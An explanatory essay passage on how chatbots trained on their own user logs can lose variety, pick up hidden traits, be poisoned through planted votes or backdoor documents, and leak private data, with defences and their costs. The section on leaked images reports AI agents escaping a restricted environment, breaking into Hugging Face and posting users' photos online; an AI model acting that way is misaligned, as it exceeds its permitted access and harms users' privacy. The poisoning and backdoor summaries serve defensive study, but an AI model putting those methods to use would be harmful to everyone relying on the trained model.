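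A model's outputs can lose variety even when its error stays bounded. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces, accumulating data slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The generated faces still differed in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) adds that a model trained on all the accumulated data can be worse than one trained on the real data alone, because synthetic data come to dominate the mix.

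Real flywheels mostly, but not entirely, resemble accumulation. Meta's, for example, replaces its selected replies for each version but keeps the older Llama examples and annotators' judgements. Meta also appears to start again from the original Llama weights, which preserves much of what the model learned in pretraining, whatever happened in version 9.

Logs also add new human messages every day, which neither set of experiments included. Shumailov and colleagues expect data about people's genuine interactions with models to become more valuable as model text spreads across the web. But a company can't accumulate these conversations if it has to delete them after 30 days.

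A commercial chatbot is therefore unlikely to degrade into nonsense about jackrabbits. Its output is more likely to lose variety gradually, and selection can cause this even when sampling errors are negligible.

### What selection does to variety

Flywheels usually train on responses that users or a reward model preferred, rather than on a random sample. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses this kind of loop. One of its examples is Midjourney, an image generator that makes four pictures for each request. A public dataset contains only the pictures that users chose to enlarge, so a model trained on it learns from users' choices as well as from Midjourney.

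In the analysis, the chance that people pick candidate $x$ is proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r(x)$ measures its appeal. If they choose from a very large number of candidates and the next model trains only on their picks, its probability of producing $x$ is

$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}.$$

Suppose a model writes half its responses in a chatty style and half in a plain one, and the chatty style scores 0.1 higher. People comparing one response of each kind would choose the chatty one only 52.5% of the time. But each round of training multiplies the odds of a chatty response by $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.105. After 20 rounds, the odds have grown by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, and 88% of responses are chatty. The chance that two random responses differ in style has fallen from 50% to 21%.

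With only two candidates per choice, the change is about half as fast, and the split after 20 rounds is 73 to 27. The change still continues until the plain style has almost vanished, even though nearly half of the choices favoured that style.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^{r}$ rises every round while responses differ in appeal, and that these differences eventually disappear. The loop thus raises appeal by reducing variety. They also show that, with many candidates, $t$ rounds of selection are equivalent to RL from the original model with a penalty of $\beta=1/t$ for drifting away from it, so twenty rounds correspond to a penalty of only 0.05. If each new version takes its predecessor as the reference, a developer can limit drift within each version and still let it build up across versions.

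Some of this narrowing is welcome, such as when the appealing responses are working programs and the others are broken ones. The loss of variety matters more for stories, advice and tone, where people want different things.

Fixed data limit the drift here too. In the example, suppose part of each round's training set comes from an unchanging collection with equal numbers of chatty and plain responses. The chatty style settles at about 69% if that part is 10% of the set, and at 52.5% if it is half. Fixed data also make the gain in appeal smaller, so the developer has to decide how much of that gain to give up for variety.

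### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Selection and filtering depend on what a person or program can detect in a response. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can also pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

In the standard experiment, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love an animal, such as cats, and have it continue sequences of random numbers. They keep only outputs made up entirely of numbers and separators. They then train a "student" model on these sequences without showing it the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the teacher's. According to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student whose teacher loved owls also mentioned owls in answers to everyday questions.

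Cloud and colleagues' explanation requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model. The instruction slightly shifts all of the teacher's probabilities, including those for numbers. Training a student with the same starting weights to match the numbers also moves it towards the teacher in other respects. Training a model with different starting weights on those numbers should not have this side effect, and Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialised models.

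Later work suggests that a shared base helps a great deal but isn't strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran many versions of the experiment on small models called Pythia, whose training histories are public. They counted how often a student became fonder of the target animal than every comparison student trained on an unbiased model's numbers:

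| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, training data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, a different model family | 14% | 2.5 points |

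The effect is the rise in the probability that the student names the animal. In Pythia, much of the signal was in how often the teacher used each number. New sequences with the same frequencies but no other pattern retained 40% to 92% of the effect.

Others doubt that the effect is robust. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended on LoRA, a method that saves compute by freezing a model's weights and training a small add-on. The effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one test, a student model named wolves 8.9% of the time before training. After training, it named them 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% of the time without a system prompt. However, Tang and colleagues got transfer when training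 all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA isn't always necessary.

A flywheel meets the condition for strong transfer unusually well, because successive versions often share a base model and each may train on the previous version's replies. If an older version had become subtly biased, deleting every visibly biased reply might not prevent the next version from learning the bias.

However, the experiments used teachers with a strong, deliberately planted preference and students trained on one teacher's output. A real training set mixes replies from several models with human text, which should dilute the signal. But logs are mostly ordinary language, which can carry more information than numbers. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered prose. Nobody appears to have shown an unplanned trait passing between versions of a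 commercial product in this way.

### When users change too

Ferbach and colleagues assume that people's tastes stay the same, but Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. They cite evidence that writing with a model changes people's tone and vocabulary, and that biased writing assistants can shift their opinions. In their mathematical model, users' preferences move part of the way towards the model's average output after every round.

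If users' tastes are fixed, the most appealing style takes over, but if their tastes drift toward what they see most, a style with a large enough head start can take over instead. Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in". If each round includes enough reference data from outside the loop, the system reaches the same balance wherever it starts. They confirmed the pattern on small image and text models, but nobody knows how quickly real users' tastes drift.

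In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to beliefs. Suppose many people tell an assistant that a certain shortcut is faster, and the next version learns to recommend it. Each person may take the recommendation as independent confirmation, although it came partly from their own messages. They then repeat the claim more confidently, and the following version learns it more strongly.

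In their model, one assistant talks with $N-1$ users who don't talk to each other. The assistant gives each user's belief a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each user gives the assistant's a weight of $\lambda_2$. If

$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2>1,$$

the group becomes ever more certain of a wrong answer, even though everyone keeps collecting accurate evidence of their own. Below the threshold, beliefs settle on the truth. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross it. A product with millions of users might seem certain to do so, but people and developers may give each voice less weight in a larger crowd, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. The model also leaves out independent fact-checking.

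They next used a language model to simulate 100 people, who all consulted an "authority" that knew only what the group believed. On four controversial topics, opinions converged near one extreme. The researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, so the result shows that the mechanism can work but doesn't show that real users would behave that way.

The evidence from real use comes from WildChat, where Qiu and colleagues extracted concepts from a year of users' messages and measured the variety of those about morality, politics or religion. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. Variety also turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of one of these models. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of variety pointed to a decline after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically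 significant.

These results are a weak test of the hypothesis. Any new version could change what people ask about, even if it had learned nothing from users, so a drop after an update could occur without a loop. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Less variety also doesn't necessarily mean false beliefs, since people who mention fewer moral concepts may have found a task they like. A company could run a better test by randomly giving some users a version trained without recent conversations and comparing what the groups write over several months.

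Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied how the phrasing of users' requests changed in WildChat. They analysed the opening messages of about 140,000 conversations by 7,955 users, separating the task from the wording around it. Long-term users kept bringing new tasks, about two new types for every three conversations, but within about five conversations they had settled on two to four ways of phrasing their requests.

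People tended to keep their early wording. Those who wrote "please" in one of their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Thirteen such words and phrases were 5.7 to 49.4 times as common later among people who had used them early. Some people are more polite than others, and although the researchers tried to adjust for such differences, they make no causal claim.

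In the study, users' requests became more similar to their own earlier requests but not to one another's, which offers little support for the fear that chatbots make everyone write alike. The study covers only opening messages from 2023 and 2024, so it can't rule out that people adopt a model's phrases in essays or emails.

If people stick with the first wording that works, a flywheel's log over-represents requests that an early version could handle. A later model then trains more on those requests and less on the ones that people gave up on. New versions may weaken this habit, since users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 started trying new wordings again.

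### Labelling, anchoring and cleaning

A developer can easily label its own model's text because its logs record who wrote each message. It can use the labels to cap the share of model text in a training set, or to keep one version from supplying too many examples. Model text that users paste into their messages is harder to label. A developer could search for matches with its own model's past responses, but not with a rival's. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that companies share information about the origin of text, but say it is unclear how to track model output at scale.

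Keeping human data has the strongest support in both theory and experiments. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that a high enough share of real data is critical for stability. The 10% and 50% cases above suggest that no single share is right for every system. Old human text also goes out of date, so a developer needs both an archive and a steady supply of new text from people who aren't using its model. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* proposes adjusting the weights of real and synthetic data so that the growing volume of model output doesn't overwhelm the real data.

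An outside check can make a model's own text useful rather than harmful as training data. In the planning experiments by Corrêa and colleagues, a model improved by training on its own solutions because a program had discarded the wrong ones. The program supplied information the model didn't have. No program can verify that a joke is funny or that a tone suits the reader, and a reward model trained on the same users' reactions is a weaker check because it may share the loop's biases.

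Meta dealt with copied style by cleaning the conversations. The chat characters overused phrases such as "OMG" (4.1%), "LOL" (3.3%) and "mind blown" (3.2%). Nie and colleagues built a program that removes or thins out such phrases and repairs broken formatting in the SFT examples and the conversations used as RL prompts. Repetitive phrases in live traffic fell by 60%. Meta also compares features such as length and emoji use in accepted and rejected replies, and checks them again after each training stage, so that engineers can see where a habit comes from.

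Deleting all earlier responses would be excessive. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaced individual past responses with neutral text and found that some had helped later answers and others had hurt them, depending on the model and task. Cleaning also makes training prompts less like real conversations. Meta got better results from recent prompts, which contain the current model's quirks. A model trained only on cleaned histories may handle real ones less well.

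## Planting false feedback

People can deliberately plant material in a flywheel's log, which researchers call data poisoning. A user can't directly edit a chatbot's weights to make it repeat a rumour or write unsafe code, but if the developer trains on public feedback, that user's votes help change the weights of the model everyone uses.

Honest votes count against a false claim only if they concern the same subject, so having millions of them offers less protection than one might expect. Suppose a log contains a million votes, of which 200 are about whether a small bank is solvent, and one person with a grudge cast 190 of those. That person supplied 0.019% of all the votes but 95% of the votes about the bank. Honest votes about recipes and Python code do not counter a false claim about the bank. Honest but unrepresentative voters can also distort training, but they don't coordinate on a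 chosen target.

### Tay and other attacks on live systems

The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took offline about 16 hours later, after it had posted racist and sexist messages. Fortune (2016) quotes Microsoft's original pitch, "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", which suggests that users taught Tay what to say.

Tay is good evidence that strangers will try to corrupt a public chatbot, but there is little evidence that they managed to retrain it. Fortune reported that Microsoft had designed Tay to repeat users' statements, and flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, a blog post, argues that users dictated the offensive messages word for word. Repetition doesn't explain why Tay answered "It was made up" when someone asked about the Holocaust, but that answer may not have come from Twitter users either. According to New America's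 *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, Microsoft had built Tay on anonymised public data and material by professional comedians. It is not publicly known whether the repeating was a built-in feature, or whether one user's messages changed how Tay replied to others.

Attacks on Gmail's spam filter are a clearer example of planted feedback. Spammers reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" so that the filter would learn to let them through, according to *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018). Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

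No one appears to have documented a successful attack of this kind on a released language model. That is only mildly reassuring, because a planted behavior can look like an ordinary mistake, and a company that found one would have little reason to announce it.

### What one user's votes can do

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested the idea on open models. Like any user, their attacker can write requests and vote on responses but can't write the responses. The attacker therefore writes requests that lead the model to produce a false claim some of the time, and upvotes the responses that contain it. The researchers mainly used Zephyr-7B-beta, a model with 7 billion weights, and checked their results on Qwen 2.5-7B. In the main tests, they used KTO to train on 2,000 examples, 200 from the attacker and the rest from a public preference dataset.

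When choosing between two statements, the model picked the one that treated an invented animal as real 5% of the time before training and up to 65% of the time afterwards. For false financial headlines, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. The third target was the coding habit of switching off the check that a program has connected to the genuine server. The trained model chose the unsafe code 53% of the time and wrote it in 60% of open-ended coding answers. Its general knowledge scores barely changed, so a standard benchmark would not have revealed these changes in behavior.

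The false facts took hold less firmly than these figures suggest. Random guessing on the two-option test would give 50%, so 65% is only a moderate preference for the false claim. When the researchers asked open questions instead, the model gave its original answers, even with up to 2,000 planted examples. In a preliminary run with 5,000 planted examples out of 10,000, false claims appeared in 16% of answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen something a model already does, such as writing careless code, than to overturn what it knows. The attack was also much weaker with DPO. The reported effect was 11% on the two-option test and 5% on open questions, although the researchers describe this as comparable to KTO.

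The experiment assumes a fairly careless developer, who trains directly on users' votes, keeps the manipulative requests in the data and lets one person supply a tenth of it. The researchers also simulated the votes rather than submitting them through a live product. When they diluted the planted data further, 100 planted examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still produced a 73% rate for the false headlines. But even BlenderBot 3's public trial collected more than 155,000 pieces of feedback, according to Xu and colleagues, and a popular assistant would collect far more.

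### A fixed number of poisoned documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study, mainly of whether dilution protects a model, by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a normal passage led to a trigger phrase and then to gibberish. They wanted to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the trigger does.

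They measured success by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. If every token had a one-in-50 chance of appearing, the perplexity would be 50. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. With 100 documents, the backdoor did not work reliably. With 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, although those documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training text and only 0.00016% of the largest's. This is probably because ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, so adding more of them doesn't counteract what the planted documents teach.

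In fine-tuning, which is closer to what a flywheel does, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 ordinary examples as with 1,000.

### Why filtered feedback is harder to poison

In both experiments, the attacker wrote the whole training example, including the bad behaviour. A user who can only vote has to get the model to produce that behaviour first, and the developer then has to select the conversation for training. Anthropic notes in its summary of the study that attackers were already limited mainly by getting their data into the training set, not by how many examples they could write. Anyone can publish a web page that a pretraining crawler may collect, but a conversation has to get through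 privacy filters, a step that removes similar requests, and perhaps human review.

Preference training also seems to pass on planted behaviour less reliably than imitation does. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes DPO training on data in which 10% of the pairs favoured a response with the attacker's opinion. Two models learned to prefer that response in nearly all the poisoned pairs, but on new prompts containing the trigger, one expressed the opinion 30% of the time and the other 7%. One possible reason is that DPO makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, which doesn't necessarily make it likely overall. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who adds preference data may need a lot of it. It also cites later work where reversing a small, well-chosen set of existing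 labels was enough, but that would normally require access to the developer's data.

The figure of 250 is also specific to a simple behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 training runs that tried to plant a hidden tool call in a model with 4 billion weights. None succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common only at about 1,000. As in pretraining, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. This part of the pretraining result probably does apply to flywheels, so a developer shouldn't assume that a larger log will make an attack fail.

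### Defences and what they cost

A cap on each account makes an attack more expensive. If the attack needs $K$ examples in the training set, each account can submit $c$ conversations, and a share $s$ of them survives selection, the attacker needs about

$$A=\frac{K}{c\,s}$$

accounts. Suppose $K=250$ and $s=4\%$. With a cap of 200, the limit InstructGPT set on prompts per user, the attacker would need 32 accounts. With a cap of 10, they would need 625. But a low cap also discards feedback from the most active honest users. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) suggests basing the limit on normal use, for example at the median, which would restrict the busier half of honest users. Bursztein proposes giving each further report from the same person less weight. If the $n$th report counted $1/n$, 200 reports from one account would carry about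 as much weight as the first reports of six people. Bursztein also warns that limits on accounts encourage a black market in fake ones.

A developer can instead require agreement among several unconnected users. Two people rarely see exactly the same response from a chatbot, so the developer has to group responses that make the same claim. The rule would block the rumour about the bank if it came from one account, but it would also block a correction that only one employee sent. An attacker with many accounts can also fake agreement. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) therefore suggests discarding votes that contradict a strong historical pattern, whoever cast them, though this also removes honest votes that contradict the pattern.

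Excluding unreliable people can change the results considerably. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent annotators from preference data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that many of the inconsistent answers were never real preferences, but a developer who applies a similar filter to users needs to check whose views the filter removes.

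Anomaly detection looks for suspicious patterns, and it works better when it considers a person's whole record. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, trained classifiers to recognise unsafe messages from labels supplied by a mix of honest users and trolls. One of their methods gives each example $x$ the score

$$\text{score}(x)=\alpha f(x)+(1-\alpha)\,\bar f_{\text{user}},$$

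where $f(x)$ is how plausible another model finds the label and $\bar f_{\text{user}}$ is the average for the same user's other examples. With $\alpha=0.5$, a label with a plausibility of 0.7 scores 0.8 if the user's average is 0.9, but only 0.45 if it is 0.2. The method removes examples below a chosen threshold. The table shows the resulting classifiers' error rates, with trolls making up half the users in the last two columns:

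| Method | Honest users only | Trolls who reverse most labels | Trolls who label disguised abuse as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious examples | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Score examples and users together | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Remove suspicious users, then examples | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Remove all troll data, with perfect knowledge | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Removing suspicious users and then suspicious examples came closest to perfect knowledge against trolls who reversed labels, but only 54% of the examples it removed were from trolls. In the last column, all three filters did worse than no filter. The data contained no correctly labelled examples of disguised abuse, so the filters had nothing reliable to compare the trolls' labels with. An attacker who picks a subject nobody else votes on creates the same problem.

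Annotators can check votes directly, as they did for BlenderBot 3. Xu and colleagues had three crowdworkers judge each sampled message. The crowdworkers rated 89.7% of the messages users had liked as good, compared with 82.5% of those without a vote. But they also judged 53.2% of the messages users had called nonsensical to be good. A developer that kept only the votes crowdworkers confirmed would lose many complaints, including some from users who knew better than the crowdworkers what they had meant. Crowdworkers may also miss an unsafe line of code or a false claim about an obscure bank.

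Delaying the use of feedback gives these checks more time and lets new accounts build up a record. Anthropic points out that defenders have the advantage of inspecting data after attackers have chosen it, and a delay increases that advantage. It also means training on older data, which is unworkable for a system like Composer's five-hour loop. But finding the problem after training is worse, because backdoors can persist. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data weakened a backdoor only slowly. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), backdoors planted in models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights survived clean SFT, DPO and RL.

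The most direct check is to train a second model without the suspect data and compare the two. This can nearly double the cost of training, and the developer must already know which data to suspect. General tests may show no difference. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the poisoned models matched the clean one on every benchmark and produced the planted command in at most 0.06% of responses without the trigger. The developer therefore needs to test both models on the subjects of the suspect votes. Even then, one comparison may not be enough. In the *SilentCall* experiments, when the number of poisoned examples was close to the threshold, the random settings of the training run determined whether the model learned the backdoor.

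## How private information can escape through training

Suppose someone tells a chatbot about an illness. The conversation can leak from the stored log before any training takes place. People or AI agents that handle the training data can pass it on. Or the finished model can memorise part of it and repeat it to a stranger. These risks need different defences:

| Where the information escapes | Example | What reduces the risk |
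|---|---|---|
| Stored log | Search engines listing ChatGPT conversations in 2025 | Short retention, strict access controls |
| Training process | OpenAI's agents posting users' images online | Removing personal details, cutting agents off from the internet |
| Trained model | A model reciting a phone number from a training example | Removing repeated text, differential privacy |

OECD's *OpenAI Removes ChatGPT Sharing Feature After Private Conversations Indexed by Google* (2025) describes the first example, in which thousands of chats became searchable. Users had created the links to these chats themselves, but many apparently did not expect strangers to find them. The leak would have happened even if OpenAI had not trained on any conversations.

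### The images that OpenAI's agents posted

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed 53 cases in which its agents had posted ChatGPT users' images on outside hosting sites. *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that the agents sent the images from OpenAI's internal training and testing systems. The people who had uploaded them had not opted out of training. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) says these users had "agreed" to training, which overstates their consent because the setting is on by default.

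Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users*, reports that the agents apparently got the images from the company's stored training data. They copied the files elsewhere; no model reproduced the images from memory. The agents may have done this because many online image tools need a web link, so an agent using one would first have to upload the picture somewhere.

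OpenAI found the cases during a review that began after a more serious incident in July, when its agents escaped a restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes that break-in mainly to an internal research model and to models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. It isn't clear whether the images were connected to the break-in. The review is working backwards month by month from July, so the count of 53 may rise. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) says that the vast majority of the data the agents sent out did not come from users.

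The links were unlisted, so a person would normally need the exact address to open an image. OpenAI had most of the images taken down and was still trying to remove the rest. *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the episode "not an appropriate use of this data" and said it predated safeguards added after the Hugging Face break-in.

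The harm from the leak is hard to judge because OpenAI would not say when the agents posted the images, or whether they showed real people or were AI-generated. The images had passed through OpenAI's privacy filtering, and the company says it can't link them to accounts. But a photograph of someone's face can identify them without a name. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that some personal details may survive the filtering, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*. If OpenAI can't link an image to an account, it presumably can't warn the person who uploaded it.

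In this case, opting out of training would have protected a user's images by keeping them out of the data the agents could reach.

Regulators are also looking at agents and training together. On 4 December, Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, published its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), which describes several weeks of talks with global technology companies on both subjects.

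### What people disclose

How much a leak matters depends on what the logs contain. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) searched 5,000 English WildChat conversations, each from a different IP address, for personal disclosures. Software detected personal information in more than 70% of the users' queries, even though the dataset's creators had already tried to remove it. The figure was 48% for translation requests, which include real letters, and 16% for requests to edit code, which include code containing real access keys.

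The 70% figure overstates the amount of private information. Most detections were names and organisations, and many of the names belonged to fictional characters. The software also mistook some code for web addresses. But there were errors in the other direction too. Mireshghallah and colleagues discarded the passport category because most of its detections were wrong, then found that one was a genuine passport number.

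They also had GPT-4 look for sensitive subjects that a detector of names and numbers would miss, such as drug use or sexual preferences. Almost 15% of queries mentioned such a subject. One user asked how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk for microdosing. The message contains nothing for a privacy filter to mask, but it could embarrass the user if anything else in the conversation identified them.

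Many disclosures were about other people. A user who wants help with an awkward email may paste in the whole thread, including a colleague's name and the price under negotiation.

WildChat probably isn't typical of commercial chatbots. It required no account, which may have attracted people who wanted to hide what they were doing. But its users knew they were sharing their conversations and still disclosed these things.

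### Lee Luda

Lee Luda, also called Iruda, a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, repeated some of the private messages its developer had collected. It attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger within a month of its release, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, and became notorious in January 2021 for abusive remarks about minorities. Users also reported that it sometimes produced what looked like real people's names, addresses and bank details.

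The material came from KakaoTalk, the country's most popular messaging app. Luda's developer, Scatter Lab, ran two other apps, Text At and Science of Love, where people uploaded their KakaoTalk chats for an analysis of their relationships. The company reused these chats for Luda. Lee (2021), in *South Korean AI chatbot developer fined for illegally collecting personal data*, puts the total at 9.4 billion messages from about 600,000 users. The friends and partners they were chatting with may not have used either app.

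Scatter Lab had used the messages to train Luda's model without removing names, phone numbers or addresses. The model chose Luda's replies from a database of about 100 million sentences that women in their twenties had sent on KakaoTalk, rather than writing them word by word. Luda could therefore repeat a private sentence exactly without having memorised it. The regulator also found that Scatter Lab had published 1,431 message sentences on GitHub, some of which contained first names and places.

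The company argued that its privacy policies mentioned the development of new services. The regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, did not accept that people who logged in to a relationship app had agreed to let a chatbot use their messages as its replies. On 28 April 2021 it found eight violations and ordered corrective measures, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) gives the total penalty as 103.3 million won, or about US$92,900, which works out to roughly 15 cents for each user whose messages the company took.

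### How a model memorises text

Most current chatbots generate their replies, so deleting a sentence from a database may not stop them from producing it. A model has memorised a passage if it can closely reproduce the passage without having it in the prompt. Extraction means getting the model to do so. In the standard test, a researcher gives the model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checks whether the model continues it word for word.

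Suppose a training example ends with a ten-digit phone number. A model that has learned nothing about the number gives each correct digit a probability of 10%, so its chance of producing all ten is one in ten billion. If training raises the probability of each digit to 90%, the chance becomes $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If the model produces the passage with probability $q$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ attempts is

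$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

With $q=1\%$, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of success. A test that tries only the model's most likely continuation could miss this passage.

Repetition raises the risk because each copy pushes the weights towards the same exact sequence. Later training may largely erase a phone number that appeared only once, since nothing else in the training data supports it, but this is much less likely if the number appeared 50 times. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once.

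Conversation data contains more repeated text than one might expect. A person may paste the same email signature into hundreds of requests. A developer may also split a 20-turn conversation into 20 training examples, each including all the earlier turns, so the opening message appears 20 times. In SFT, developers usually train the model to predict only the assistant's responses, which gives some protection to what users typed, but not to details the assistant copies into its response, such as the user's address at the top of a letter it drafts.

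Fine-tuning a model on repeated personal data can make it much more likely to leak that data. Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025), in *Assessing and Mitigating Data Memorization Risks in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, tested small models, including versions of GPT-2 and Gemma 2. The models leaked 0% to 5% of the sensitive items before fine-tuning and 60% to 75% afterwards. The researchers had deliberately repeated those items, so these rates are closer to a worst case than to an estimate for ChatGPT.

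The training method also affects how much a model memorises. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) found in *Measuring Memorization in RLHF for Code Completion* that a model was much less likely to memorise examples used for a reward model and RL than examples it imitated directly. Learning directly from preference pairs, with a method related to DPO, was riskier than RL. RL is probably safer because the model trains on its own replies and the user's words are only the prompt. But after RL, the model still retained most of what it had memorised during an earlier SFT stage.

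Even so, models can reproduce RL data. In *Extracting Alignment Data in Open Models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave open models only the marker that normally opens a user's turn. The models then wrote user requests, many of which closely resembled examples from SFT or RL. Exact matching would have found at most a tenth of these, because the wording or numbers had changed slightly. The extracted examples came from datasets of maths problems and instructions, so they show that post-training data can escape, but not how often private chats do.

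No comparable public measurement exists for the logs that companies use to train their chatbots. Outsiders can't check whether a phone number in a response came from someone's conversation or a public web page, or was generated by chance.

### Limiting one person's influence

Filters and deduplication remove information that a developer knows how to look for. Differential privacy instead limits how much any one person's data can affect the model, whatever the data contain. A training method $M$ satisfies user-level $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy if

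$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

for every set $S$ of possible trained models, where $D$ and $D'$ are any two datasets that differ only in that one of them includes all of a particular user's data and the other includes none of it.

Training is partly random, so the same data can produce many different models. If $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is close to zero, adding a person's data hardly changes the chance of any training result. A second number, $\delta$ (delta), allows a tiny exception to this limit and should be far smaller than one divided by the number of users.

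Epsilon also limits what an observer can learn. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that your conversations were in the training data and then studies the model. Ignoring $\delta$, the most certain they can become is

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

| Epsilon | Largest possible change in probability | Observer's greatest certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% |
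| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% |

The guarantee looks almost worthless at 8, although these are worst cases and a real attacker would usually learn much less.

To get such a guarantee, the developer works out how each user's data would change the weights and shortens any update $g_u$ that is longer than a limit $C$. This is called clipping. The developer then adds random noise to the total before averaging over $n$ users:

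$$\bar g=\frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_{u=1}^{n} g_u\min\left(1,\frac{C}{\|g_u\|}\right)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right].$$

Suppose $C=1$ and one person's data would produce an update of length 50. Clipping shortens the update to length 1, so in a group of 10,000 users that person can move the average by at most 0.0001. With $\sigma=1$, the noise on each weight is typically also about 0.0001, which helps hide whether the person took part.

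That noise is small for each weight but adds up across a billion of them. Its total length is about $\sigma C\sqrt{d}/n$, where $d$ is the number of weights, or 3.2 in this example, while the average of the clipped updates can't be longer than 1. Much of the noise cancels out over many steps, but the model still learns more slowly and less accurately. With a million users per step, the total noise falls to 0.03. Large companies can therefore use this protection more easily than small ones, though they also pay for much more computing.

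Clipping tends to discard the most from users whose language or needs the model handles badly, because their updates are usually the longest. These are also the users whose data could improve the model most.

A flywheel can also weaken the privacy guarantee by training on the same person's data many times. In the simplest calculation, the epsilons add up. If a developer uses someone's conversations to train 15 versions, each with an epsilon of 1, the guarantee for all the versions together can be as weak as an epsilon of 15.

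### Google's keyboard and VaultGemma

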